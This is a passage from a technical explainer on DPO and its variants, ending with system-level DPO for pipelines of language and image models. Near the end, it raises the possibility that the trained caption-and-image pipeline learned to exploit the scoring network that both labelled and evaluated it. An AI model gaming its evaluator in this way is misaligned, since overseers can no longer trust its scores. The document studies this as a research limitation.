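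| Model | Preferred token | Dispreferred token | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

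The displacement is harmless in the first row. In the others, training on two tokens with similar meanings made a token with the opposite meaning more likely. This experiment used one-token answers and a single training pair, whereas other researchers had attributed displacement to long answers, large datasets or small networks.

The cause is how a language model scores tokens. Each token has a vector, and its score is the inner product of that vector with another vector that summarises the text so far. A DPO step moves the summary vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's vector. In an invented example, each token's vector has two coordinates, one for how negative the word is and one for how absolute it is. The preferred token "No" is at (2, 0), the dispreferred token "Never" is at (3, 1), and "Yes" is at (−2, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No"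 gives (−1, −1). Adding this to the summary vector changes the score of "No" by −2, "Never" by −4 and "Yes" by +2. This lowers the loss because "No" gains on "Never", but "Yes" gains on both.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. To compute it, they sum the vectors for each answer, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. They tested the score by training on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated several models' answers to the same prompts. The preferred answers' log-probability fell further in sets with higher scores and rose in sets with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the fall. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on test pairs too, and attributes it partly to the way UltraFeedback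 was built, since different models often give similar answers to the same prompt.

DPO can make a model refuse unsafe requests less often even when the training is meant to make it refuse more. Razin and colleagues tried to increase refusals in two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They sampled two answers to each unsafe request from the model itself, and an automatic judge marked refusals as preferred. If the answers were both refusals or neither was, a reward model picked the better one. Both models already refused most requests, so over 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate had dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on test requests. The training aimed only at refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the result.

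One fix adds an ordinary fine-tuning term to the loss to directly raise the log-probability of the preferred answer, and this stopped refusal rates from dropping. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusal rates further. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but the drop returned beyond that. Choosing pairs with a clear contrast mattered more here than changing the loss.

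DPO-positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead penalises any fall of the preferred answer below its reference probability:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l) - \lambda \max\big(0,\, -\rho_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big]\Big)$$

With log-ratios of −8 for the preferred answer and −26 for the rejected one, and a $\lambda$ of 5, the penalty raises the loss from 0.15 to 2.3. With +9 and −9, the penalty is zero and the loss is still 0.15. The drawback is that the penalty also applies to preferred answers that ought to become less likely. If both answers in a pair are bad, the preferred one is only less bad, and a fall in both probabilities may be right. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that a preference pair does not reveal whether both answers are good, both are bad, or only one is good.

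*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives another reason why a preferred answer's probability may fall. A training step raises an answer's probability if the answer wins more of its comparisons than the current implicit rewards predict, and lowers that probability if the answer wins fewer. An answer that wins one comparison can therefore still lose probability if its implicit reward is already too high for its overall win rate.

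Viano and colleagues propose recording how much better the preferred answer is, for example as the gap between two GPT-4 ratings. Their main method subtracts a multiple of this gap from the margin, so that pairs with a wider gap need a larger difference in log-ratios. Across three models of seven or eight billion parameters, the method had a higher average win rate against the reference model on two chat benchmarks than DPO, IPO and the other methods tested. But the modified loss still depends on the log-ratios only through their difference, so both answers can still become less likely.

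### What a limited network does with unlimited data

A network that cannot set every probability separately may be unable to raise one answer without lowering another. Gopalan and colleagues construct an example in which this makes DPO harmful even with unlimited, perfectly Bradley-Terry data. There are three answers with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy has a single parameter $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta = \frac{1}{e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta} + 1}\,\big(e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1\big)$$

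At the start, $\theta$ is 0 and each answer has a probability of one third, so the expected reward is 1. Raising $\theta$ makes the first answer more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers. People prefer the first, with a reward gap of 1, and DPO matches this by raising $\theta$. If beta is 2, it stops near $\theta = 0.5$, where the three probabilities are 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31 and the expected reward has fallen to 0.88. If most comparisons had been between the first two answers, DPO would have lowered $\theta$ and the expected reward would have risen to about 1.09. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower $\theta$ in either case, because it uses the rewards of all three answers to evaluate each change.

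In this example the reference model covers every answer equally, so good coverage alone does not guarantee a good result. The result also depends on the mix of comparisons, which a developer who collects whatever pairs are available does not control. The proof applies to large values of beta, which keep the policy close to the reference model.

Gopalan and colleagues' repair, AuxDPO, adds an extra number to each training answer's implicit reward in the loss. These numbers absorb the part of the true reward that the network cannot express. A penalty keeps them from absorbing anything that should change the policy. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with several methods and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Before this training, it scored 25.4%.

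| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on other MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPO-positive | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

All three variants beat DPO here. The differences are much larger in the first column, where the training pairs were largely unrelated to the test. In the second column, IPO and DPO-positive gain less than two percentage points over DPO, and changing the data makes far more difference than changing the loss.

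### DPO against PPO

A limited network can also hurt RLHF, because its reward model may be unable to express the true reward. Shi and colleagues compare the methods in all four combinations, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. In the table, "fresh pairs" are sampled during training from distributions that depend on the current policy.

| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy express the best policy? | Better method |
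|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF, and fresh pairs may not help DPO catch up |
| No | Yes | DPO |
| No | No | Either, depending on the case |

If neither the policy nor the reward model is adequate but both can express the same rewards, RLHF and ordinary DPO perform equally well, and DPO with fresh pairs can outperform both. Experiments with GPT-2-large and a known harmlessness score agreed with the theory. RLHF did better than DPO with fresh pairs when the researchers froze half of the policy's layers, and worse when they severely weakened the reward model.

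A policy is usually harder to learn than a reward model, because a reward model scores the complete answer, while the policy's probability for each token must reflect which continuations are likely under the reference model and how good they will be. Shi and colleagues prove that learning the policy can therefore require more data. In a simple task with two-token answers, where the reward depends on only $k$ of the text's $d$ features, a reward model's squared error shrinks like $k \log d / n$ with $n$ pairs, whereas DPO's shrinks no faster than $d/n$. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, the reward model's advantage appeared as the number of pairs fell.

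This helps explain why published comparisons disagree. DPO beat PPO in the 2023 experiments, but better-tuned PPO beat DPO a year later. Shi and colleagues cite further tests by Xu and colleagues, on safety and programming, in which PPO won with a perfect reward signal, and work by Ivison and colleagues (2024) in which PPO won with a good reward model. They attribute DPO's success in 2023 to PPO's weak reward model, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat the version of PPO that used the true reward.

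The evidence therefore favours PPO for a developer who has a good reward model and the resources to tune reinforcement learning. DPO is safer if the reward model would be poor, and it takes much less compute in either case.

### Fixed pairs and fresh pairs

DPO can over-optimise the margin on its stored pairs, even though it has no separate reward model whose errors the policy could exploit. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Fisch and colleagues in which implicit rewards grow without limit and even the preferred answers end up with almost no probability. The probability moves instead to answers that nobody compared, about which the stored pairs contain no information.

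On-policy pairs address this. The developer samples two answers from the current model, has a person or another model choose between them, takes some DPO steps and repeats. If training on "No" over "Never" has made "Yes" more likely, "Yes" will start to appear among the samples and be rejected, so further training corrects a mistake that fixed pairs would leave in place.

Sampling on-policy only at the start of training is not enough for this. In the refusal experiment, the researchers sampled pairs from the models they trained, but they did so only once, and most pairs contained two similar answers. Repeated sampling requires a judge throughout training, which makes DPO less simple.

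Shi and colleagues show that a DPO step on fresh pairs approximates a step on the RLHF objective if the pairs are sampled suitably. The approximation gets worse as the rewards grow or when the implicit rewards are far from the true ones.

*P²-DPO* (2026), which deals with models that answer questions about images, goes further and argues that the KL penalty makes it mathematically impossible to learn a preferred answer that the reference model would never produce. This is true only if the reference probability is exactly zero, which language models normally do not assign. In practice, the difficulty depends on beta and the reward gap. If an answer starts out $10^{50}$ times less likely than another, the best policy at a beta of 0.1 makes them equally likely only when the first answer's reward is about 11.5 higher. People's choices rarely imply such a large gap, so a model may learn less from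 pairs written by a much better model than their quality suggests.

### Trouble with the reference model

DPO measures progress from the reference model, which may give a higher probability to the wrong answer. The weight on a pair can then drop while the model being trained still ranks the two answers wrongly, which *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls premature satisfaction. In the paper's example, beta is 1 and the reference model's log-odds for the preferred answer over the other are −3, which makes the preferred answer about 20 times less likely. Training has raised the log-odds to −1, so the preferred answer is still less likely, but the margin over the reference is already 2 and the weight on the pair has dropped to 0.12.

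With a beta of 0.1, the same log-odds would leave the weight at 0.45, so this example alone makes the problem look worse than it often is. But log-odds of −30 and −10 are quite possible for long answers, and these bring the weight back to 0.12.

Yuan and colleagues found that about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs had negative log-odds even when the reference model had already had preference training. Some of this must be due to answer length rather than bad judgement.

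Their repair, HyPO, replaces the reference model's log-odds with zero whenever they are negative. In the example, this raises the weight from 0.12 to 0.73. The DPO loss is unchanged for pairs where the reference model favours the preferred answer. On two benchmarks where a language model judges chat answers, HyPO achieved an average relative improvement of 41% over DPO.

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the best RLHF policy makes the preferred answer the more likely one. They propose a constraint that keeps the target for each pair from being negative. But the derivation of the loss needs only the reward gap, and the formula for that gap holds whichever answer is more likely, so the derivation doesn't require their condition. With reference log-odds of −3, a reward gap of 1 and a beta of 1, the RLHF optimum has log-odds of −2, and DPO with enough data reaches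 the same value. Yang and colleagues have found a limit of both methods, which is that the preferred answer can remain less likely even at the optimum. IPO has this limit too. According to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), its loss can reach zero with the pair still in the wrong order if the reference log-odds are below $-1/(2\beta)$.

It is also doubtful that the preferred answer should always be the more likely one. In use, a model generates an answer rather than choosing between two given texts. A detailed 300-word answer can be better than "I don't know" and still have a far lower probability, because the same content can be worded in so many ways. HyPO's benchmark gains suggest that training harder on these pairs helps in practice, but they do not show that making the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one is the right goal.

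Other methods drop the reference model altogether. SimPO, from 2024, divides each answer's log-probability by its length and asks for a fixed margin $\gamma$ between the results:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. An answer of 100 tokens with a log-probability of −120 now scores −1.2 per token, which is higher than the −1.5 for an answer of 40 tokens with a log-probability of −60. The score also omits the reference model, which brings training closer to how the model generates text, since generation doesn't use the reference model either. ORPO, from the same year, adds a preference term to the ordinary fine-tuning loss, so one training stage replaces two.

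Both methods save memory, but they lose the restraint the reference model provides. Yuan and colleagues cite evidence that training becomes markedly less robust without it. Another group of methods therefore keeps the reference model and improves it, for instance by updating it during training. Updating it moves the starting point of the comparison closer to the current policy, but also lets the policy drift further from the original model.

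### How developers use DPO now

Developers of open models describe their training in the most detail. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3 (2025) in three stages: fine-tuning on example answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error. The last stage relied heavily on mathematics, programming and other tasks whose results a program can check. DPO prepares the model for this last stage, which takes more compute.

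For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the preferred answers came from Qwen3-32B and the dispreferred ones from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. Nobody had to compare the answers, because the pairs were labelled by model size. Neither model was the one in training, so these pairs go against the advice to use on-policy data, but they have the clear contrast that Razin and colleagues recommend.

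Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) with several rounds of fine-tuning and DPO. It drew most of the pairs from the best models of earlier rounds, which kept the data close to the current policy. Meta also added a fine-tuning term on the preferred answers to stop their log-probability from falling. It left formatting tokens out of the loss because they occur in both answers, so the loss would push their probability up and down at once.

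Some developers no longer use DPO in their main recipe. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (2024) had a DPO stage before reinforcement learning, but the largest Qwen3 models (2025) alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without a DPO stage. Like DPO, reinforcement learning can train qualities that a program cannot check, such as tone and helpfulness, by using a reward model.

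## The loss for a pipeline whose intermediate outputs are recorded

To apply DPO to a pipeline, a developer needs the probability of a whole run, meaning every output the components produced for one request, including those the user never saw. System-level DPO (SysDPO), which Wang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, has two versions. The simpler one, SysDPO-Direct, requires a record of every intermediate output in both runs of a pair. The other is for data that contain only the final outputs.

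### The pipeline as a graph

Wang and colleagues represent a pipeline as a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. Each point is either the user's input or one piece of output. An arrow from one point to another means that a component took the first as input to produce the second. In the pipeline that produces three images for a request, arrows run from the request to the captions and from each caption to its image.

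When a model in a pipeline keeps revising its own draft, each draft is a separate output and gets its own point in the graph. Arrows run only from earlier drafts to later ones, so the graph has no loop.

From here on, $x$ is the user's input, $y_i$ an intermediate output, $z_j$ a final output, and $s$ the collection of all outputs in a run. The parents of an output, written $\mathrm{Pa}$, are the points whose arrows lead to it. The probability of the run is then a product with one factor for each output:

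$$p_\theta(s \mid x) = \prod_{i} p_\theta\big(y_i \mid \mathrm{Pa}(y_i)\big) \prod_{j} p_\theta\big(z_j \mid \mathrm{Pa}(z_j)\big)$$

This is the chain rule from single-model DPO, with whole outputs in place of tokens. If a planner writes a certain plan with probability 0.3, and a tool user given that plan writes a certain query with probability 0.5, the run has probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The formula is correct only if the graph shows everything each component received. For example, if the image generator also received the previous image, the graph would need an arrow for that input.

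For the image pipeline, the language model writes all its captions as one text $y$, which a program splits into $y_1$ to $y_n$. The run's probability is

$$p(s \mid x) = p_\psi(y \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\phi(z_i \mid y_i)$$

where $\psi$ stands for the language model's parameters and $\phi$ for the image generator's. The generator contributes one factor per image, and all of them share the same parameters.

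Wang and colleagues' other example is a "mixture of agents", in which three language models each answer the user's question. In a second round, each model receives the question and all three answers and writes a new answer. A final model then combines the new answers. The product has seven factors, and each of the three models accounts for at least two of them.

### The loss for a whole run

SysDPO-Direct treats a run as a single long output and puts its probability into the DPO loss. Let $\rho_k(s)$ be the log-ratio of component $k$, which is the log of the probability it gives to its own recorded outputs in the run, minus the same quantity for its reference copy. The log-ratios of the components add up, as those of single tokens do:

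$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\, s_w,\, s_l)}\left[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_k \big[\rho_k(s_w) - \rho_k(s_l)\big]\Big)\right]$$

Here $s_w$ is the run with the preferred final output and $s_l$ is the other run. Wang and colleagues define the preference between two runs by their final outputs alone, so nobody has to judge the captions. One beta applies to the whole pipeline, so the penalty for a given amount of KL divergence is the same in every component.

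The two runs usually contain different captions, but the user's request, which is the input to the pipeline as a whole, is the same in both. The derivation therefore works with a single partition function $Z(x)$.

It helps to see where the generator's own partition function goes. Suppose there is one caption and one image, the run has reward $r$, and the two models together can represent the best distribution over runs, which separate models cannot always do. Let $V(y)$ be the sum of $p_{\text{ref}}(z \mid y)\, e^{r/\beta}$ over all possible images $z$ for the caption $y$. The best models then satisfy

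$$\beta \rho_{\text{image}} = r - \beta \log V(y), \qquad \beta \rho_{\text{language}} = \beta \log V(y) - \beta \log Z(x)$$

$V(y)$ differs between the two captions but cancels when the log-ratios are added. The language model's log-ratio measures how promising a caption is for this generator, and the generator's log-ratio measures how good the image is given the caption. An ordinary DPO loss for the generator alone, on the same two images, would have no language-model term to cancel $V(y)$, so it would fit the wrong quantity.

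### Why text between the models no longer blocks training

Text blocks a gradient that has to pass through it, and in this loss none has to. The captions are recorded data, as fixed as the user's request. The image generator's term depends on the recorded caption but not on the language model's parameters, so changing those parameters affects only the language model's own log-probability of the caption. Let $m$ be the margin between the two runs, and let $\log p_k(s)$ be the log-probability that component $k$ gives to its own outputs in run $s$. The gradient for component $k$ is

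$$\nabla_{\theta_k} \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_k} \log p_k(s_w) - \nabla_{\theta_k} \log p_k(s_l)\big)\Big]$$

Apart from the weight $\sigma(-m)$, this involves only component $k$, so the models could run on separate machines. For each pair, every machine would send the difference between its component's two log-ratios, receive the weight computed from the sum of these differences, and do the rest locally.

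The language model learns about the images only through the label. If people prefer the second set of angry cats, training makes the captions behind it more likely and those behind the first set less likely. A gradient from the pixels back to the caption might have shown which words made the difference. This loss avoids differentiating through text, so its gradient lacks that information and the model has to learn it from many pairs.

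The same separation works in reinforcement learning. *PromptRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model and an image generator on a shared reward without passing any gradient between them.

### One weight for every component

The weight $\sigma(-m)$ depends on the whole run, so all trained components receive the same weight from a pair. Consider the travel assistant from earlier, with invented log-probabilities and a beta of 0.1:

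| Run | Component | Log-probability under reference | Log-probability now | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Planner | −20 | −18 | +2 |
| Preferred | Tool user | −12 | −13 | −1 |
| Dispreferred | Planner | −22 | −25 | −3 |
| Dispreferred | Tool user | −10 | −10 | 0 |

The log-ratios add up to +1 for the preferred run and −3 for the other. The difference is 4, so the margin is 0.4, the loss is 0.51 and the weight is 0.40. The planner contributes +5 to the difference and the tool user contributes −1, which means the planner has moved in the right direction and the tool user in the wrong one. If the tool user were trained alone on this pair, its weight would be 0.52.

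Now suppose the planner keeps improving until its log-ratios differ by 30, while the tool user doesn't change. The total difference is 29, the margin is 2.9 and the weight drops to 0.05. The tool user is still shifted towards the dispreferred run, but this pair now has little effect on its training.

That may be fine if the first itinerary was better because of its plan, since the tool user then had nothing to learn from the pair. But if the second itinerary was worse because the tool user queried the wrong date, the planner has lowered the loss by learning to avoid a good plan, and the pair now does little to correct the tool user. The loss is equally low in both cases because it doesn't depend on which component was at fault. A component that learns quickly, or that writes long outputs whose log-probabilities can change a lot, is likely to account for most of the margin.

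### Frozen components and outside tools

A frozen component is identical to its reference copy, so its log-ratio is zero for every run and doesn't affect the loss. If the planner in the example above is frozen, only the tool user's difference of −1 remains, which gives a margin of −0.1 and a loss of 0.74. Training doesn't require a frozen component's probabilities, so the component can be a commercial model that returns only its output.

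*POET* (2025) trains such a pipeline, although its loss is ordinary DPO. A language model writes several expanded versions of a short image request, and a frozen image generator draws each one. A third model, which can interpret images, compares the results on several criteria, and these comparisons are combined to select one winning and one losing version per request. The language model is then trained with DPO on these pairs, and the procedure repeats for several rounds. The images determine which versions win and lose but do not appear in the loss.

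Researchers who train a single model to use tools do much the same. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025), a model interacts with an environment over several turns, and the loss includes the tokens the model wrote but not those from the environment. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), Xiong, Shi and colleagues did the same with models that solve mathematics problems by writing code and reading an interpreter's output. They checked only the final answers. A fine-tuned Gemma model with seven billion parameters improved from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on MATH, which is harder.

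Wang and colleagues set the probability of an external tool's output to 1 because they assume the tool is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. The terms for an unchanged tool cancel even if its outputs are random, but Xiong and colleagues show that the loss matches the RLHF objective exactly only when the tool is deterministic. Otherwise an error term remains, because the best distribution over runs would make tool outputs that lead to high reward more likely, and training cannot change the tool.

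The same applies to a frozen image generator. Suppose caption A always leads to an image with a reward of 0, while caption B leads to a reward of 3 half the time and −1 half the time. B's average reward is 1 higher than A's, and RLHF would train the language model on that gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose B's image over A's 95% of the time when its reward is 3 and 27% of the time when its reward is −1, or 61% overall. DPO fits the 61%, which corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.45.

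Luck can even reverse the order of A and B. If B's image has a reward of 10 one time in five and −1 otherwise, its average reward is 1.2, but people choose it over A only 42% of the time, so DPO makes B less likely. Such extreme rewards are probably rare, and someone who wants reliable images might prefer A anyway. But the example shows that DPO on a pipeline with a frozen, random component can produce a different policy from the one that maximises the RLHF objective, even with unlimited data.

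### Image generators without a computable likelihood

Training the image generator as well requires its log-probability for each image, which most image generators cannot provide. Stable Diffusion, for example, is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it in each of $T$ steps until an image remains. Each step has a simple probability distribution, but the image's probability is the total over the countless sequences of steps that could produce it.

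Wang and colleagues solve this with Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues published in 2024 for a single image generator. It relies on how diffusion models learn. During ordinary training, a program takes a finished image $z_0$, picks a step $t$ and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 for small $t$, where the image is almost clean, and close to 0 for large $t$. The network receives the noisy image, the step and the caption, and predicts the noise. Its denoising error is the squared distance between the prediction and the true noise, multiplied by a weight $w_t$:

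$$\ell_\phi(z_t, y) = w_t\, \big\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\phi(z_t, t, y) \big\|^2$$

A model that gives an image a high probability should be good at removing noise from it, so its denoising error can be used in place of the missing log-probability. The derivation makes this precise in four steps.

1. Replace the image with the whole path from noise to image. The log-ratio of a path is a sum of one log-ratio per step.

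2. Sample the path by adding noise to the finished image, since nobody knows which path the generator took or would have taken. This makes it possible to use any stored image.

3. Write the sum over steps as $T$ times the average over a randomly chosen step, and move that average outside the function $-\log \sigma$. The function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the result is at least as large as the loss from before the move. A training step then needs only one noise level instead of all $T$.

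4. Average over the possible next points on the path. The log-ratio for a step then becomes the reference model's denoising error minus the current model's.

For a pipeline with captions and images, the score of a run inside the loss is therefore

$$D(s) = \log \frac{p_\psi(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + T \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\ell_{\text{ref}}(z_{i,t}, y_i) - \ell_\phi(z_{i,t}, y_i)\big]$$

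and training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[D(s_w) - D(s_l)]\big)$. Suppose $T$ is 1,000 and the generator's errors, added up over the images, are 0.004 lower than the reference model's for the preferred run and 0.002 higher for the other. The image terms are then +4 and −2. If the language model's log-ratios are +2 and −1, the scores are 6 and −3. With beta at 0.1, the margin is 0.9, the loss is 0.34 and both models receive a weight of 0.29.

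A request for three images requires six noisy images per pair. Both the current and the reference generator must process each one, so a training step takes twelve passes for each pair. The language model's reference log-probabilities can be computed in advance, but the generator's reference errors depend on the noise, which is normally drawn again at each step.

Minimising an upper bound is reasonable because the actual loss can never exceed it, but the bound may be loose. If the margin is 3 at half of the noise levels and −1 at the other half, the loss at the average margin of 1 is 0.31, but the bound, which averages the two losses, is 0.68. *SDPO* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) counts instability that depends on the noise level among the main weaknesses of Diffusion-DPO. In a pipeline, this instability also affects the language model. Its own log-probabilities are exact, but its weight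 on a pair depends on the noise level and noise that the program drew.

The bound also applies to a loss over paths rather than one over finished images. Sampling the paths by adding noise is an approximation that can make the loss too high or too low. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a variant called D3PO that instead takes noisy images from the generator's denoising process. This requires access to that process, not just to the finished image.

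Simplifying the weights $w_t$ is convenient, but it can cause another difficulty in a pipeline, because it may make all the error differences too large or too small by some factor. When an image generator is trained alone, a different beta compensates for this. In a pipeline, beta also multiplies the language model's log-ratio, so the factor changes how much each model contributes to the margin.

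### The image-sequence experiment

Wang and colleagues tested the method on the three-image requests that the untrained models often failed, such as a lake with more and more ice. The scoring network rated 40 attributes of scenes, each from 0 to 1. GPT-4 wrote the requests in four styles, ranging from plain descriptions to wishes and hypothetical questions. For each request, Llama-3-8B wrote captions and Stable Diffusion XL drew the images to produce four sequences, which gave six pairs to compare.

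To decide which sequence in a pair was better, the researchers combined the scores $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ of the three images:

$$q = a_3 - a_1 - \left| a_2 - \frac{a_1 + a_3}{2} \right|$$

The formula gives a high value when the score increases greatly from the first image to the last and the second image's score is halfway between. Scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 give the maximum of 1. However, images in the wrong order can get a higher value than images in the correct order. Scores of 0, 1 and 0.9 give 0.35, although the last two images are the wrong way round, while correctly ordered scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 give only 0.2.

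The size of the dataset is uncertain. The paper describes 250 requests for each of the 40 attributes, which would make 10,000 requests and 60,000 pairs, but it gives the total as 6,000 pairs, and the appendix does not resolve the discrepancy. A total of 6,000 pairs would fit 1,000 requests, perhaps 25 per attribute or 250 in each of the four styles. This smaller figure is more plausible because an earlier version of the paper reports about four hours of training on two A100 GPUs. One pass over 60,000 pairs in that time would leave about half a second of GPU time per pair, which seems too little for an eight-billion-parameter language model and six images.

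The researchers then trained Llama-3-8B together with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older and smaller image generator, and also trained each model with the other frozen. They measured how often the three scores rose in the correct order:

| Trained models | Sequences in the correct order |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Image generator only | 38% |
| Language model only | 65% |
| Both | 73% |
| None, but choosing the best of four sequences by $q$ | 67% |

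Most of the improvement comes from the language model. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its control over the captions, and the graph supports their explanation. The image generator draws each image from one caption without access to the others, so it has no information about whether a lake should have more ice than the one in the previous image.

Training both models together gives the best result, but there is little sign that they learn to cooperate beyond what each learns separately. Training only the image generator gains 6 points, and training only the language model gains 33. Adding both gains to the baseline would give 71%, close to the 73% from joint training. Running the two separately trained models together would be a more direct test.

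If each sequence had an independent 32% chance of being in order, at least one of four would be in order 79% of the time. The best of four is actually in order only 67% of the time, probably because some requests fail every time and because $q$ does not always pick a correctly ordered sequence. The jointly trained pipeline does better with a single attempt, so it generates a quarter as many images, and it does not need the scoring network when in use.

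The paper does not state the size of its test set, so it is hard to judge how reliable the 8-point gap between 65% and 73% is. A gap of that size would be just within the usual margin of error with 200 test requests, and well outside it with 1,000. The earlier version of the paper gives 70% for joint training and 35% for training the image generator alone, with the other three figures unchanged. In that version, the average $q$ rose from −0.20 before training to 0.23 after training only the language model and 0.25 after training both. Training the language model clearly helps, but it is less clear how much is gained by also training the image generator.

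The 32% may also come from a different pipeline. The paper's introduction attributes it to Llama-3-8B with Stable Diffusion XL, but the trained pipelines used Stable Diffusion 1.5. If the introduction is right, part of the difference between the first row and the others comes from the change of image generator, and the trained pipelines' performance before training is unknown. This does not affect the comparison among the three trained pipelines.

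The captions in the training pairs were on-policy data at the start of training, since the same Llama model had written them. The images, however, came from Stable Diffusion XL, so Stable Diffusion 1.5 learned from images it might never have produced itself. This could be another reason why training Stable Diffusion 1.5 helped so little. The labels also reflect how well a caption works with Stable Diffusion XL, and a caption that suits one generator may not suit the other.

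A more serious limit is that the same scoring network labelled the pairs, chose the best of four and evaluated the results. No people judged the images. The experiment shows that SysDPO-Direct can train two models towards a shared target, but a pipeline that had learned to exploit the network's mistakes would score just as well.

One of the paper's examples gives some reason for concern. Before training, the captions for a lake with increasing ice described a lake without ice, then a thin layer, then a frozen lake. These captions follow the request, but the first two images showed no clear progression. After training, for a similar request about the thickness of the ice, the second caption described an autumn scene where "there should be no ice yet". Wang and colleagues present the resulting images as an improvement, with a smooth increase in ice. But going by the captions, the first two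 images should have had no ice. The language model may have learned wording that makes this generator draw what the user wanted, or it may have learned that wintry scenery raises the network's score for ice.

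## The loss when only the final output is known

Most preference datasets contain only pairs of final answers, without the intermediate outputs that SysDPO-Direct needs. These answers often come from people or models outside the pipeline, in which case the pipeline never produced any intermediate outputs to log. Wang and colleagues designed SysDPO-Sampling, the other version of their method, for data without intermediate outputs.

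### A sum over possible drafts

Their test pipeline has two language models. The drafter writes an answer $y$ to the user's question $x$. The refiner receives the question and the draft, and writes the final answer $z$. As with recorded runs, the probability of a draft and a final answer together is the product of one factor per model. Many different drafts could lead to the same final answer, so the probability of that answer is a sum over all of them:

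$$p_\theta(z \mid x) = \sum_{y} p_1(y \mid x)\, p_2(z \mid x, y)$$

Suppose the drafter can write only three drafts, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the refiner turns them into a particular final answer with probabilities of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.05 respectively. The products are 0.006, 0.060 and 0.005, so the total probability of that final answer is 0.071. Most of this comes from the second draft, although the drafter writes it only 30% of the time.

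A real drafter has far more options. Wang and colleagues limited drafts to 256 tokens, but that still leaves far too many possible drafts to sum over, as with the partition function. Nearly all of them contribute almost nothing to the sum, but there is no quick way to find the ones that matter, because each draft's contribution depends on what the refiner would do with it. Taking logs does not help, since the log of a sum does not split into one term per model.

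The same sum arises in a single model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call the DPO loss on the summed probabilities statistically correct, but it is impractical to compute. The usual substitute samples one piece of reasoning with each answer and uses their joint probability, much as SysDPO-Direct does with a recorded run. The log-ratio then includes an extra term for how much more likely the model has become to use this particular reasoning when it gives this answer, even though nobody judged the reasoning.

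The substitute is also noisy. Zhu and colleagues sampled five responses per question from three models and found that the variance of the log-probability was 1.2, 3.7 and 10.2 times as high with reasoning as without. Their remedy averages the usual loss with one for answers written without reasoning. With it, a seven-billion-parameter model reached a win rate of 26.1% on a chat benchmark, compared with 18.3% for DPO on the reasoning alone, although the extra answers also gave the model more training data. Neither approach suits a dataset of other people's answers, which come without reasoning or drafts.

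### How SysDPO-Sampling works

SysDPO-Sampling replaces the full sum with a sum over a few drafts. Each training step on a preference pair has four parts:

1. The current drafter writes $k$ different drafts, $y^1$ to $y^k$, for the question.

2. The current and reference drafters each compute the log-probability of every draft. The current and reference refiners do the same for both of the dataset's answers, given each draft.

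3. For each answer, a program adds up the products over the drafts, once for the current models and once for the reference models:
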